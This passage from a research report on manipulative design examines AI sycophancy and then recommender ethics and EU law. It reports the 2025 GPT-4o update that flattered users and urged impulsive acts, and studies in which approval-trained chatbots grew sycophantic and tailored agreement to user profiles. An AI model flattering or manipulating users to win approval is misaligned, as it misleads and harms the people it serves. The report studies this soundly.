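A few months later, on 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model. The updated model had been trained partly on the approval of real users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning with several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It calls this an early assessment, and it has not published an experiment that separates the effect of the ratings from that of the other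 changes.

The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response and released the model, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when user tests look good.

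OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and said the company would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This might help, since people may come to regret advice they liked at first. But if a company measures long-term satisfaction by continued use, it creates the incentive that Carroll and colleagues studied. A reward based on what users think of the advice months later would be safer, though a system could influence that opinion too.

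The episode confirms that training a chatbot on approval can make it behave in ways its own makers consider harmful, and that tests with users can miss the problem. It is weaker evidence that chatbots target vulnerable users, because OpenAI describes a change in the model's general behaviour and doesn't report whether those users got worse replies than others.

### Hearts and thumbs

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), published by Meta, reports a more controlled test on a live chatbot. Users of Meta's assistant can add a heart to a reply, but they did so for only about 1 reply in 1,000. The researchers trained a model to predict which replies would get a heart, then used its predictions as a reward alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety.

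Users randomly received one of three versions of the chatbot. A small reward for hearts raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 per cent compared with no reward, and a larger one raised it by 28 per cent. The replies became more positive and bubbly. When hearts had too much weight, the chatbot repeatedly ended with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", apparently because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. Scores for helpfulness and safety fell somewhat. The model that predicted hearts also tended to give lower scores to replies that rightly refused a request.

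Because assignment was random, the reward must have caused the increase in hearts. Han and colleagues also found that people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot a week or two later. This correlation gives a company a reason to value hearts, but it doesn't show that the extra hearts benefited anyone.

Real users sometimes approve of potentially harmful replies. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with Claude got more thumbs-up than average when they had a moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions. People who leave ratings may not be typical users, but a company would train on their ratings. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable, well below the 2 per cent in the simulation, although Williams and colleagues saw little sign that the targeting weakened as the vulnerable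 group got smaller.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Sycophancy has causes besides user ratings. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of open models, from before they were trained as assistants to their final release. Even the earliest versions moved towards a wrong answer when the question included someone's claim that the answer was right, and they gave more weight to a professor than to an unreliable source. They rarely gave up a correct answer when the user objected, but every version with later training did so more often than the model it started from. Some deference therefore comes from the text models learn from, while backing down in conversation seems to come from later training.

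That later training can produce sycophancy even when it isn't based on users' approval. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three collections of human ratings and found only a weak preference for agreeable replies, often when agreeing was right. They then asked a language model to write marking criteria for qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony. Some criteria rewarded replies that avoided correcting users "even when the user is factually wrong".

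The researchers trained a small model on criteria for 20 such qualities, chosen because they seemed likely to encourage sycophancy. It agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9 per cent of test cases, compared with 36.9 per cent when the criteria favoured the opposite qualities. The difference is small, but it arose without users approving any answers, so a company can't rule out sycophancy just by ignoring thumbs-up ratings.

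Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, including GPT-5.2, adding a short profile of the user just before their message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Without any profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34 per cent of messages from users who seemed closed to disagreement, and with 14 per cent of messages from users who seemed open to it.

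So models already adjust how much they agree depending on the person, which is one part of targeting. But the users in this test were invented, and someone who dislikes being contradicted isn't necessarily vulnerable.

### Newer models and real decisions

Sycophancy remains common but doesn't seem to be increasing. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent the same 60 messages to 102 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Fable 5.1. In each message, a user leaned towards one option in a decision. Every model gave more arguments for that option than against it, but there has been no upward trend since 2024.

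They also had 1,500 people make decisions, such as how to invest or how much to give to a stranger, with or without advice from a sycophantic chatbot. The advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, probably because the chatbot also supplied useful information. Most of the 249 experts they surveyed had expected it to drive those people further apart. A chatbot told to be even more sycophantic had no significant effect in either direction. People found it slightly less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one, which suggests that companies have little to gain from adding more flattery.

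For most people and most decisions, then, ordinary sycophancy may do less harm than many researchers fear. But an average over 1,500 people can't show what happens to a vulnerable few, and Williams and colleagues' simulation suggests that the harm would fall on them.

### What a company could test

A company with a live chatbot could answer much of the question. It could train two copies of a model identically, except that it rewards only one for users' approval. Volunteers would let researchers use their past messages. They would also fill in standard questionnaires on depression, gambling and impulse control, which neither copy would see. Both copies would reply to the messages, and clinicians would grade the replies without knowing which copy wrote them. If the approval-trained copy gave worse advice mainly to vulnerable people, the reward would be the likely cause. If it gave worse advice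 to everyone, that would suggest general sycophancy instead.

Nobody would receive these replies, so the test would be fairly safe, but it couldn't measure harm. It would also need many volunteers, because if 1 in 300 people is severely vulnerable, a sample of 100,000 would include only about 330 of them.

Changes in people's tastes would take longer to detect. A video app could ask users what they want to see, then randomly assign them to one of two recommenders, one that maximises engagement over a single session and one that maximises it over several months. After the trial, it would give both groups the same neutral feed for a few weeks and ask again. If the long-term group's wishes had moved further than the other group's towards whatever keeps people watching, the recommender would have changed what they wanted. The company would also have to ask whether they were glad of the change,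 since a new taste can be an improvement.

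## When is steering manipulation, and which of a person's wishes should count?

A streaming service can keep people watching by commissioning a better series, and nobody would call that manipulation. It can also start the next episode automatically before the credits have finished. Philosophers who have tried to define manipulation would disagree about whether this counts, and the same disagreement applies to many of the practices in earlier sections.

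### Three kinds of autoplay

Here are three invented versions of autoplay. In the opt-in version, a viewer turns autoplay on because she dislikes reaching for the remote, and she can turn it off just as easily. In the default version, everyone gets the same visible ten-second countdown unless they switch it off. The company introduced it because it raised viewing hours. In the adaptive version, a viewer has set a bedtime reminder for eleven. The service's software has detected that people like her tend to keep watching if the countdown is shorter. After eleven, it cuts her countdown to three seconds without telling her, and she watches two more episodes.

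Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define online manipulation as using information technology to influence someone covertly, by finding and exploiting weak points in how they decide. An influence is covert if people aren't aware of it and couldn't easily become aware of it. The default countdown isn't manipulation by this definition, since everyone can see it and guess what it is for. The same three authors reached a similar conclusion about Uber's practice of lining up a driver's next fare before the current ride ends, since drivers may feel pressed but know what is going on. The adaptive countdown is manipulation by this definition, because the viewer sees the three seconds but not the records used to set them.

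Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, rejects the view that manipulation must be hidden, because people often manipulate each other in plain sight. One of his examples is a marketing expert who is about to turn thirty and keeps seeing adverts for baby products. She knows exactly how the targeting works and had no plans for children, yet she begins to have doubts. Requiring secrecy would also, oddly, make manipulation depend on how alert the target is. A car salesman who plays on a buyer's pride would not be manipulating the buyer if the buyer noticed. A government that accepted this might educate buyers instead of regulating salesmen.

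Another common idea is that manipulation bypasses reason. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) explains why this is hard to make precise. A strict reading covers only things like subliminal messages, which leaves out guilt trips, nagging and all three kinds of autoplay. If the idea covers any influence that isn't a reason, it includes graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a date. A more workable version is that manipulators use something other than reasons to make a person's deliberation worse. The default countdown arguably does this, because it removes a pause in which viewers might have asked whether to go on. But viewers can still ask that in ten seconds, and the definition doesn't specify how much time they need.

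Klenk defines manipulation by the attitude of the manipulator, who wants someone to do something and chooses a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons that person has for doing it. A company can test itself by asking whether it would have used the same feature even if the feature revealed no reason for users to go along. The default countdown is manipulation because the company wanted the viewing hours and would have used it anyway. The opt-in version isn't, if the company is only saving the viewer some effort and not trying to make her watch more. Klenk accepts that his definition also covers a great deal of ordinary selling and much of what parents do with small children. He therefore doesn't treat manipulation as wrong in itself, so a company could admit to it and still ask what harm it had done.

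His definition is easier to apply when software chooses the method. If manipulation requires someone to intend the hiding, a company whose system found the three-second countdown by trial and error could truthfully say that nobody intended it. Carelessness is easier to establish, because an investigator can look up what the company trained the system to maximise. The same is true of chatbots, which can give reasons fluently but, if trained to win users' approval, are rewarded whether or not those reasons are good.

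The encyclopedia also describes a 2025 theory by the philosopher Robert Noggle, in which manipulation works by getting someone to make a mistake. The mistake may be a false belief, a misplaced emotion, or a lapse caused by weak control over desire. On Noggle's theory, the default countdown manipulates viewers who had decided to stop, but not viewers who want another episode.

| Manipulation is influence that… | Opt-in | Default | Adaptive |
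| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| is hidden and exploits a weakness | No | No | Yes |
| makes deliberation worse | No | Arguably | Yes |
| is careless of the person's reasons | No | Yes | Yes |
| works through a mistake | No | For viewers who meant to stop | Yes |

### Something has to happen when an episode ends

The company could defend its default by saying that it has no neutral option. When an episode ends, the next one either starts or doesn't, and many viewers will go along with whichever the company picks. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein made a similar argument in their 2008 book *Nudge*, using a cafeteria where customers take more of whatever the director displays prominently. As Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain the argument in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, the director can't just give customers what they would choose on their own, because their choices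 depend on the display, so she may as well arrange the food to make them better off "as judged by themselves". Thaler and Sunstein call an arrangement a nudge if it predictably changes what people do without forbidding any option or changing its cost much.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the counterexample of a crowded subway car. A man on his way to a job interview can't avoid bumping into other passengers, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door just as it closes. Similarly, the company has to pick some default, but that doesn't entitle it to pick one because the default exploits people.

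Sunstein defends nudges in *Misconceptions about nudges* on the grounds that they leave people free to choose otherwise, and that many of them, such as calorie labels, help people to choose. This defence works fairly well for the default countdown, which a viewer can stop. It is weak for the adaptive countdown because, although the viewer is still free to stop, the system adapts to prevent her from doing so.

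Yeung (2016), in *Hypernudge*, argues that nudges continuously adapted by data, which she calls hypernudges, differ from fixed ones. A speed hump is fixed, and it slows an ambulance as much as a speeding driver. Google Maps adapts, immediately giving a driver who ignores a turn new directions from their current location. Yeung describes three feedback loops in hypernudges. The system changes what a person sees in response to what they do, sends data back to the designer to use for other purposes, and adjusts each person's options using trends across the whole population. Hypernudges can also affect far more people at once, since a change to Facebook's feed can reach millions while a speed hump slows one or two cars at a time.

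Yeung also doubts that consent makes this legitimate. She cites an estimate that reading the privacy policies people accept online would take 244 hours a year. Facebook once altered the feeds of nearly 700,000 people to test whether emotions spread between users, and said they had agreed to the experiment by accepting its terms of service. Yeung thinks that even people who validly consent to the use of their data haven't thereby agreed to be deceived.

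She describes hypernudges as extremely powerful, but in the largest trial of persuasive chatbots, personal data made the chatbots only slightly more persuasive. Her point that hypernudges adjust constantly is more convincing. A cafeteria director can't rearrange the counter for each customer, but a feed can change what it shows within a minute if someone loses interest. Her own example of Google Maps also suggests that adaptation isn't objectionable in itself. The app is useful because it adapts its directions to a destination the driver chose, whereas a video app usually adapts to meet a goal the company set.

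### The viewer at dinner and the viewer at midnight

If viewers are to set the goal, someone has to decide which of their wishes should count. A viewer may plan at dinner to be in bed by eleven, then press play at midnight. Most of the research in earlier sections gives priority to the plan, including Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves and the experiment with time limits.

The economist Robert Sugden thinks this kind of reasoning often rests on an unjustified assumption. With Infante and Lecouteux, he describes it as a belief in an "inner rational agent", a self with consistent preferences trapped inside a psychological shell that makes errors. On this view, removing the errors would reveal the person's true preferences. All three doubt this. In one experiment they cite, students who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while students choosing between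 a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Such a large gap seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which figure is mistaken.

Another of their examples poses more of a problem for research on screen time, because it concerns choices made in advance. Workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. Those who chose in the late afternoon, when most people are hungrier, were more likely to pick an unhealthy one than those who chose after lunch, even when the delivery time was the same. So a plan can depend on how someone feels when they make it. A viewer who plans at breakfast how much to watch that evening might make a different plan after a bad day at work.

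Infante and colleagues also imagine a man called Joe, who is more likely to take the cream cake if it is prominently displayed, and a "SuperReasoner", who is just like Joe but has Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. They ask whether the cake's position would still affect SuperReasoner's choice. If SuperReasoner likes cake and fruit about equally and takes whichever he notices first, he has made no error to correct. However, they accept that some choices are plainly mistakes, such as paying more than necessary for identical electricity.

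Sugden (2016), in *Do people really want to be nudged towards healthy lifestyles?*, argues that Thaler and Sunstein use "as judged by themselves" in two senses. Sometimes they mean what people would choose with full information, attention and self-control. But a man who has eaten fatty food for years, and is sure his diet is sensible, doesn't want to be nudged, even if he is wrong about its effect on his heart. At other times they have in mind people who admit to a weakness. Thaler once took away a bowl of cashews that his dinner guests were finishing off before the meal, and they thanked him. Sugden agrees that these guests wanted what Thaler did, but objects that such cases are much rarer than the argument of *Nudge* requires.

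Sugden's concession matters here because staying up past one's own bedtime is more like eating the cashews than trusting in a bad diet. People's demand for commitment devices, such as limits on their own phone use, is good evidence of this. Researchers could learn that people wanted help without reconstructing anyone's rational inner self.

This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. According to *Sugden v. Sunstein on Nudging, Round 3* (2019), a blog summary of Sugden's later rejoinder, the test "as judged by themselves" is useful only if it can decide between the judgements a person makes in different contexts. People who set time limits often extended them, and each extension was also a choice. One reason to go by the original limit is that they set it in advance, when present bias had no effect. But they may then have underrated a pleasure they weren't feeling.

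Asking people again the next day would help. If someone supports the limit before and after, and objects only while the countdown is running, the case for the limit is strong. If she is glad she stayed up, the limit may have been the mistake. But even the next day's answer can mislead. *Better Off, as Judged by Themselves* (Sunstein, 2017) separates cases where people already know what they want, or have a self-control problem, from cases where they would be content with either outcome, or where the nudge itself shapes what they later prefer. Someone who became a fan of a long series because a service steered her to it might well be grateful, but she would also have been grateful for a different series.

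Beck (2023) argues in *The Econ within or the Econ above?* that economists can correct people's preferences without assuming an inner rational agent. He relies on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, not how well the person reasons. A viewer who intends to sleep at eleven and thinks she should, but starts another episode, has attitudes that clash. An observer can point this out without claiming to know her true self. But she could end the clash by going to bed or by giving up the plan, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

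### Who gets to call it a mistake?

Sugden counts a government as paternalistic if it steps in to correct a person's failure of judgement for that person's own good. By this definition, a law that capped everyone's viewing at two hours a day for their own good would be paternalistic, but a law that made streaming services honour the limits viewers set for themselves would not, because the judgement is the viewer's own. The cap might still be justified, especially for young children, but its supporters would have to defend it as paternalism.

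Sugden also criticises Thaler and Sunstein for inferring in *Nudge* that many obese people must be choosing badly because obesity is harmful, without identifying an error in their thinking. Someone who sees four hours of video a day in a log might likewise conclude that the viewer has lost control, when she may be housebound or just like television.

Good intentions don't remove the problem either. The encyclopedia discusses a man who manipulates a friend into sticking to her decision to leave an abusive partner. He may well be justified, but it would have been better if he could have helped her without manipulation. An app that shamed people into going to bed on time would face the same criticism.

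Economists often address their advice to a well-meaning planner. On a streaming service, the planner is a company that earns more when viewers watch more. If the company gets to decide what fully rational viewers would want, it has a financial incentive to conclude that they would want more television. A regulator doesn't share in the profits, but it has aims of its own and knows far less about each viewer. It therefore seems best to leave the decision to viewers where possible. This does little for naive viewers, who won't ask for a limit. A service could reach them by making everyone choose whether they want autoplay, with neither answer selected in advance, though the order of the two buttons could still influence the choice.

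### Clear cases and contested ones

The adaptive countdown is manipulation on every definition in the table. The company hides how it works, exploits a known weakness, ignores the viewer's reasons and works against a wish she has expressed. Any practice with all four features is exploitation on any of these definitions. Such a practice is also exploitation, or close to it, on Sugden's view of preferences, because nobody has to guess what the person wanted. The same would be true if a bookmaker secretly timed offers for the moments when a customer usually breaks the betting limit he has set.

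When a case has fewer of these features, whether it counts as manipulation depends more on the definition. The companion chatbots that answered a goodbye with a guilt trip did so openly, so this wasn't hidden influence. It would still be manipulation by Klenk's definition if the companies kept those replies only because they hold people's attention. The shopping chatbot favoured sponsored books secretly, but it didn't go against any wish its customers had expressed, and they seemed about as content with their books as other readers. Default autoplay is contested because it works openly, even though it may defeat many viewers' plans.

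Regulators may not need to define manipulation first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the philosopher Anne Barnhill would rather identify the particular feature that makes people object to an influence and ask whether it is a problem. Sunstein doubts that anyone can define manipulation precisely, but he has used an approximate definition to propose a legal right against some forms of it. An investigator could start with a company's test records, which might show whether it shortened the countdown for people who had asked to be reminded of their bedtime.

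## Which changes in design protect people, and do they work?

Companies have run their largest tests on safeguards that also bring users back, such as asking people which videos match their interests. There is much less evidence for safeguards that would help someone stop watching and get to bed on time. Few people use these when they are optional, and a company that made them compulsory might lose viewers to a rival that did not.

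### Recommending what people will actually watch

A recommender that simply picked the most worthwhile videos could fail, because people don't have to watch what it recommends. Anwar and colleagues give each video two values for each user. Enrichment is what the user truly gets out of it, and temptation is its pull at the moment of choosing. The user picks the option with the highest score:

score = w × enrichment + (1 − w) × temptation

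Here w is the weight a person gives to enrichment when choosing, typically about 0.25 in the researchers' simulations. Activities outside the service have scores too. Suppose the nurse has a w of 0.25 and would otherwise scroll through another app.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long classic film | 10 | 2 | 4 |
| Popular science show | 6 | 7 | 6.75 |
| Cat clips | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
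| Another app | 1 | 8 | 6.25 |

If the service recommends only the film, she goes to the other app and gets 1. If it recommends only the science show, she watches it and gets 6. Adding the cat clips to the list makes her worse off, because she picks them and gets 2. On an evening when she should be studying for an exam (enrichment 9, temptation 4, score 5.25), the best recommendation is the film, which she will ignore and study instead.

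The value of recommending a video is therefore:

chance she picks it × its enrichment + chance she doesn't × average enrichment of what she does instead

Anwar and colleagues prove that always recommending the highest-value video is the best strategy, even over many rounds, if the platform knows everything except which alternative the user has at that moment.

A real platform can't observe enrichment or temptation. The researchers assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. If the weight is 0.75 in ratings and 0.25 in choices, the cat clips have a rating score of 3.75 and a choice score of 7.25. Their enrichment is then (3 × 3.75 − 7.25) / 2 = 2, as in the table. A platform would also have to estimate the weights and ask people how worthwhile their time off the platform is.

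The method gave users more enrichment than recommenders based on clicks or ratings, both in simulations and with data from MovieLens, a collection of 32 million film ratings. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people turned down, so the researchers simulated those choices and treated their own model's estimates as the truth. The method works if people behave as the model assumes, but nobody has yet tested that on a live service.

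### A large benefit for a small loss

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) examines how much engagement a platform would have to give up to benefit its users. In its model, a platform shows two items per visit, and the user picks one or neither. Popular items are worth 1 to everyone on average. Niche items are worth −1 to most people but a great deal to a few. If that group is small enough, showing only popular items maximises engagement, and users pick something on 84.5 per cent of visits. When the platform shows one item of each kind, users who dislike the niche pick something on only 75.5 per cent of visits.

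The researchers' method, PEAR, starts by showing each user one popular item and one niche item. If the niche group is very small, PEAR shows a user only popular items after the first time they pass over the niche one. About 91 per cent of people who dislike niche items pass over the first one on their first visit, so the trial does them little harm.

PEAR lowers engagement by 10.6 per cent and raises users' benefit by 29.3 per cent when a company cares only about the current visit. If the company values each visit 99 per cent as much as the one before, engagement falls by only 0.12 per cent and users' benefit rises by 53.4 per cent.

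That gain depends heavily on the model's assumption that the rarer a taste is, the more each item is worth to someone who has it. An item is worth 99 to that person if 1 user in 100 loves the niche, and 999 if 1 in 1,000 does. Nearly all the benefit goes to this small group. The model also assumes that users always choose what is best for them, so PEAR can discover neglected tastes but doesn't help with self-control. If the niche were betting videos and a user couldn't resist them, PEAR would count each click as a success.

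### Asking users what they want

On real platforms, the usual alternative to clicks is to survey users. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarises a workshop with staff from seven platforms. Staff from several of them said that predicted survey answers correlated with people staying on the platform. The group knew of no clear public evidence for this, but Meta has since published some.

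Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes asking a random sample of viewers how well a video matched their interests, then training a model to predict everyone else's answers. In a test with more than 10 million users, ranking partly by these predictions raised the number of high ratings by 5.4 per cent and engagement by 5.2 per cent. This is good evidence that surveys can improve recommendations. But Meta didn't ask whether viewers still wanted to be watching, so at midnight the nurse could truthfully give another dumpling video a high rating even if she wanted to stop.

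In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, also at Meta, asked people how likely they were to come back for more posts like the one they had just seen. Using predicted answers in the ranking raised sessions per user by 0.03 per cent over 14 days and reduced "not interested" feedback by 2.6 per cent. The researchers also asked whether a video was worth the viewer's time, which is closer to the nurse's problem. Those answers did not significantly improve predictions of who would return the next day, so a company that chooses questions to increase return visits has little reason to ask that one.

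Smaller studies have asked people more directly what they want. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), 48 per cent of participants preferred a feed built from an interview about their wishes, while 29 per cent preferred the baseline feed. People who filled in settings by hand showed no reliable preference for the resulting feed. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults put together their own news feeds, which resembled an engagement-maximising feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did.

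The curated news feeds still contained about as many opposing political views. But when Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by what users said they wanted, the feeds lost many tweets from the other political side. As a possible remedy, they put the less hostile tweets first when a user wanted several equally. This greatly reduced hostility without narrowing the feed, though there were only about twenty tweets per user to choose from.

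Ranking by what is good for society is different from ranking by what users want. The experiment mentioned earlier, from *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), made people's Facebook, Reddit and X feeds less divisive. Political hostility fell slightly, by 0.027 standard deviations, but people's reported experiences of the platforms got slightly worse, by 0.038 standard deviations, and their wellbeing didn't change.

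### Limits, pauses and autoplay

Even with better ranking, people may still watch videos late into the night. Time limits address this directly, but their effect depends on how easily people can bypass them. TikTok gave teenagers a default limit of 60 minutes a day, which they could extend by entering a passcode. Michigan Public (2024) reported, from internal documents in Kentucky's lawsuit against TikTok, that average use in the company's own tests fell only from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. A project manager wrote that the feature's goal was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage".

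The limits in Allcott and colleagues' experiment, which people chose themselves and often couldn't extend at once, cut use by 22 minutes a day.

A short pause before an app opens can also work. David Grüning, Frederik Riedel and Philipp Lorenz-Spreen (2023) studied 280 users of one sec, an app that makes people wait when they try to open another app and then asks whether they still want to continue. The users gave up 36 per cent of the time. But they had installed one sec themselves, so they already wanted to use such apps less.

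*How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency* (Lukoff, Liao and colleagues, 2021) reports that, in a survey of 120 American YouTube users, autoplay and recommendations were the main features that made people feel less in control. Brennan Schaffner and colleagues tested the effect of switching autoplay off in an experiment with 76 American Netflix users, and found that it reduced both daily viewing and session length (*An Experimental Study of Netflix Use and the Effects of Autoplay on Watching Behaviors*, 2025).

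Kleinberg and colleagues' model of two selves can illustrate how much ending infinite scroll could help users. At a moreishness of 0.9, their user watches ten wanted videos and nine unwanted ones, for a benefit of 1. If the page stops after every five videos, and the stop always gives the foresighted self a chance to leave, the number of unwanted videos falls to about 1.8 and the benefit rises to 8.2. The session shrinks from 19 videos to about 12, so a company that judged the change by session length would reject it. Real users might learn to tap through the stops without thinking.

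### Why people who need a limit don't set one

In the example from the first section, a present-biased person thinking a day ahead values an evening of scrolling at −1.5, so a sophisticated person would put in effort worth up to 1.5 to set a limit that prevents it. A naive person sees no use for a limit, so even ten seconds in a settings menu is too much trouble. Sophisticated people may also fail to set one because they keep putting it off, as people do with cancelling a subscription.

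Defaults affect people who never open the settings menu. Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few per cent of users adjust what their feed shows them, other than by following accounts. They also cite an internal Meta document about an option to hide like counts on posts. When people had to turn the option on, 0.72 per cent did. When it was on by default, 35 per cent left it on and the rest switched it off, so people were still free to choose.

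Reminders can help too. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, built a browser extension for YouTube Shorts that lets people describe what they want to see and adjusts the feed to match. One version asked short questions while people scrolled and updated the feed automatically. With the other, people had to remember to refine their wishes and update the feed themselves. Over ten days, people with the first version refined their wishes 11.5 times on average, compared with 0.14 times for the others. They also said they wanted to see 49.3 per cent of the videos in their feeds, compared with 20.3 per cent for the others. With only 15 participants, the exact figures mean little, but the gap in use is hard to dismiss.

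These results point to a limit that is on by default and that people can adjust in advance but can't remove the same evening. A naive person would get it without asking. Some people would find it a nuisance, and someone happy with three hours a night would have to change the setting once.

### What a system should not learn

Another approach is to keep companies from learning people's weaknesses. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) compares simulated video recommenders that know users' values, their irrationalities, both or neither. It concludes that knowing the irrationalities is more dangerous than knowing the values, because a system can then exploit users without giving them anything of value.

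Better ranking could be misused. Anwar and colleagues' recommender has to estimate how tempting each video is to each person, and a company could use the same estimates to choose the most tempting videos.

Banning particular signals also offers limited protection. If the betting app from an earlier section deleted the times of its customers' deposits, its model might infer much the same thing from how often they deposit. Banning all estimates of vulnerability would remove protection as well, since a bookmaker needs some way to identify people at risk before it can stop marketing to them. A more precise rule would let companies use a risk score to withhold an offer but never to make one. An auditor could check compliance by comparing how many offers people with high and low scores receive.

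A simpler rule, such as a ban on betting offers after eleven at night, needs no data about individuals. It would also cover weaknesses that most people share, like the one Dezfouli and colleagues exploited in the space-bar game.

### Written rules for chatbots

Some AI developers publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's Model Spec tells its models not to flatter users or steer them towards the model's own agenda. In October 2025 OpenAI added a section that discourages language likely to isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the chatbot. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means such as evidence and sound argument, never by exploiting psychological weaknesses. It accepts reliance on Claude if the person would endorse it on reflection, and that endorsement is close to what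 Costa and Halpern call a second-order preference.

Such rules are useful only if someone checks whether the models follow them. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that it had tested its models on more than 1,000 difficult conversations with users who seemed emotionally reliant. Its automated grader judged 97 per cent of a new model's replies acceptable, up from 50 per cent for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the standard, chose the conversations and built the grader itself. When clinicians graded replies to users in distress, they agreed with each other only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a single compliance figure is less exact than it looks.

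Outsiders can run some tests without a company's help, such as saying goodbye to a companion chatbot 200 times and counting the replies that try to make the user feel guilty. Other tests, such as the audit of users' logs proposed by George and colleagues, require internal records.

Tests before release also tend to be too short and to measure outcomes that are too broad. According to Cunningham and colleagues, platforms typically decide whether to launch a feature after one or two weeks. Ranking changes usually shift general wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations even after one to six months, so a short test would almost certainly miss the effect. Narrower measures work better, such as the number of unwanted messages teenagers get from strangers. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people. YouTube addressed this in one case by adjusting its recommender to protect the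 5 per cent of users who saw the most unhealthy content.

### If a rival keeps the cat clips

Suppose the nurse's video service replaces cat clips with the science show, but a rival app still offers the clips. The clips score 7.25 and the show scores 6.75, so she switches to the rival and gets 2 instead of 6. The first service has lost a viewer without protecting her. Anwar and colleagues leave competition between platforms to future work, but in their model it can undo the benefit of a better recommender.

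The main counterargument is that people eventually leave services that waste their time, so better ranking keeps more users in the long run. Cunningham and colleagues cite two experiments that support this, both of which would have favoured the wrong choice if they had ended after two weeks. YouTube ranked sensational, tabloid-style videos lower, and watch time fell by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. By three months it had recovered and was higher than in a comparison group. Facebook removed some of the quality measures that limit clickbait and pages full of adverts for a random group of users. These users were more active than others after a month but less active after two years.

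Other changes reduced engagement for as long as researchers measured it. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users largely chronological feeds in 2020, time spent fell on average by 20 per cent on Facebook and 10 per cent on Instagram over three months. The losses that Stray and colleagues found on Facebook and Reddit, and the gain on X, were each less than half a minute of desktop use a day.

Even when better ranking brings people back, it may not help them with self-control. Clickbait disappoints people within seconds, which gives them a reason to leave, but a feed that is enjoyable for ten minutes and hard to stop using for the next hundred may bring naive users back every night.

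Competing video apps have reason to adopt interest surveys and clickbait filters, which can pay for themselves. They can also offer time limits that hardly anyone uses, because these cost them almost nothing. Phone makers can offer effective locks, since they generally depend less on viewing time than video apps do, but naive users won't switch them on. Page breaks and firm default limits would reach those users, but they work by reducing the viewing time that a video app sells to advertisers. An app therefore has little reason to introduce them unless its rivals must do the same.

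## What does European law forbid?

No European Union law in force specifically requires video apps to add page breaks, although a law could make them all do so at the same time, so that none loses viewers to a rival by going first. The AI Act bans AI systems that manipulate people into seriously harmful decisions, and the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to look for and reduce harm caused by their designs. The Digital Fairness Act is only a proposal, published on 11 November 2026 by the European Commission, which drafts EU laws and enforces some of them. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) points out that this proposal and the KIDS Act, another recent proposal, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

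### The AI Act's two bans

Article 5 of the AI Act has applied since 2 February 2025. Breaking it can cost a company up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ban in paragraph 1(a) covers an AI system only if it meets four conditions:

1. The system uses a subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one.
2. The aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
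3. The person therefore takes a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm to them or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The Commission published guidelines on these bans in February 2025. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the EU's Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the Act means.

A subliminal technique is one that people can't perceive, such as an image shown too briefly to notice. A manipulative technique doesn't have to be hidden. According to the Act's preamble, people may know about it and still be unable to control or resist it. The guidelines accept that a system can learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or from rewards for users' approval, without anyone intending it, even though the Act's word "purposefully" seems to require intent.

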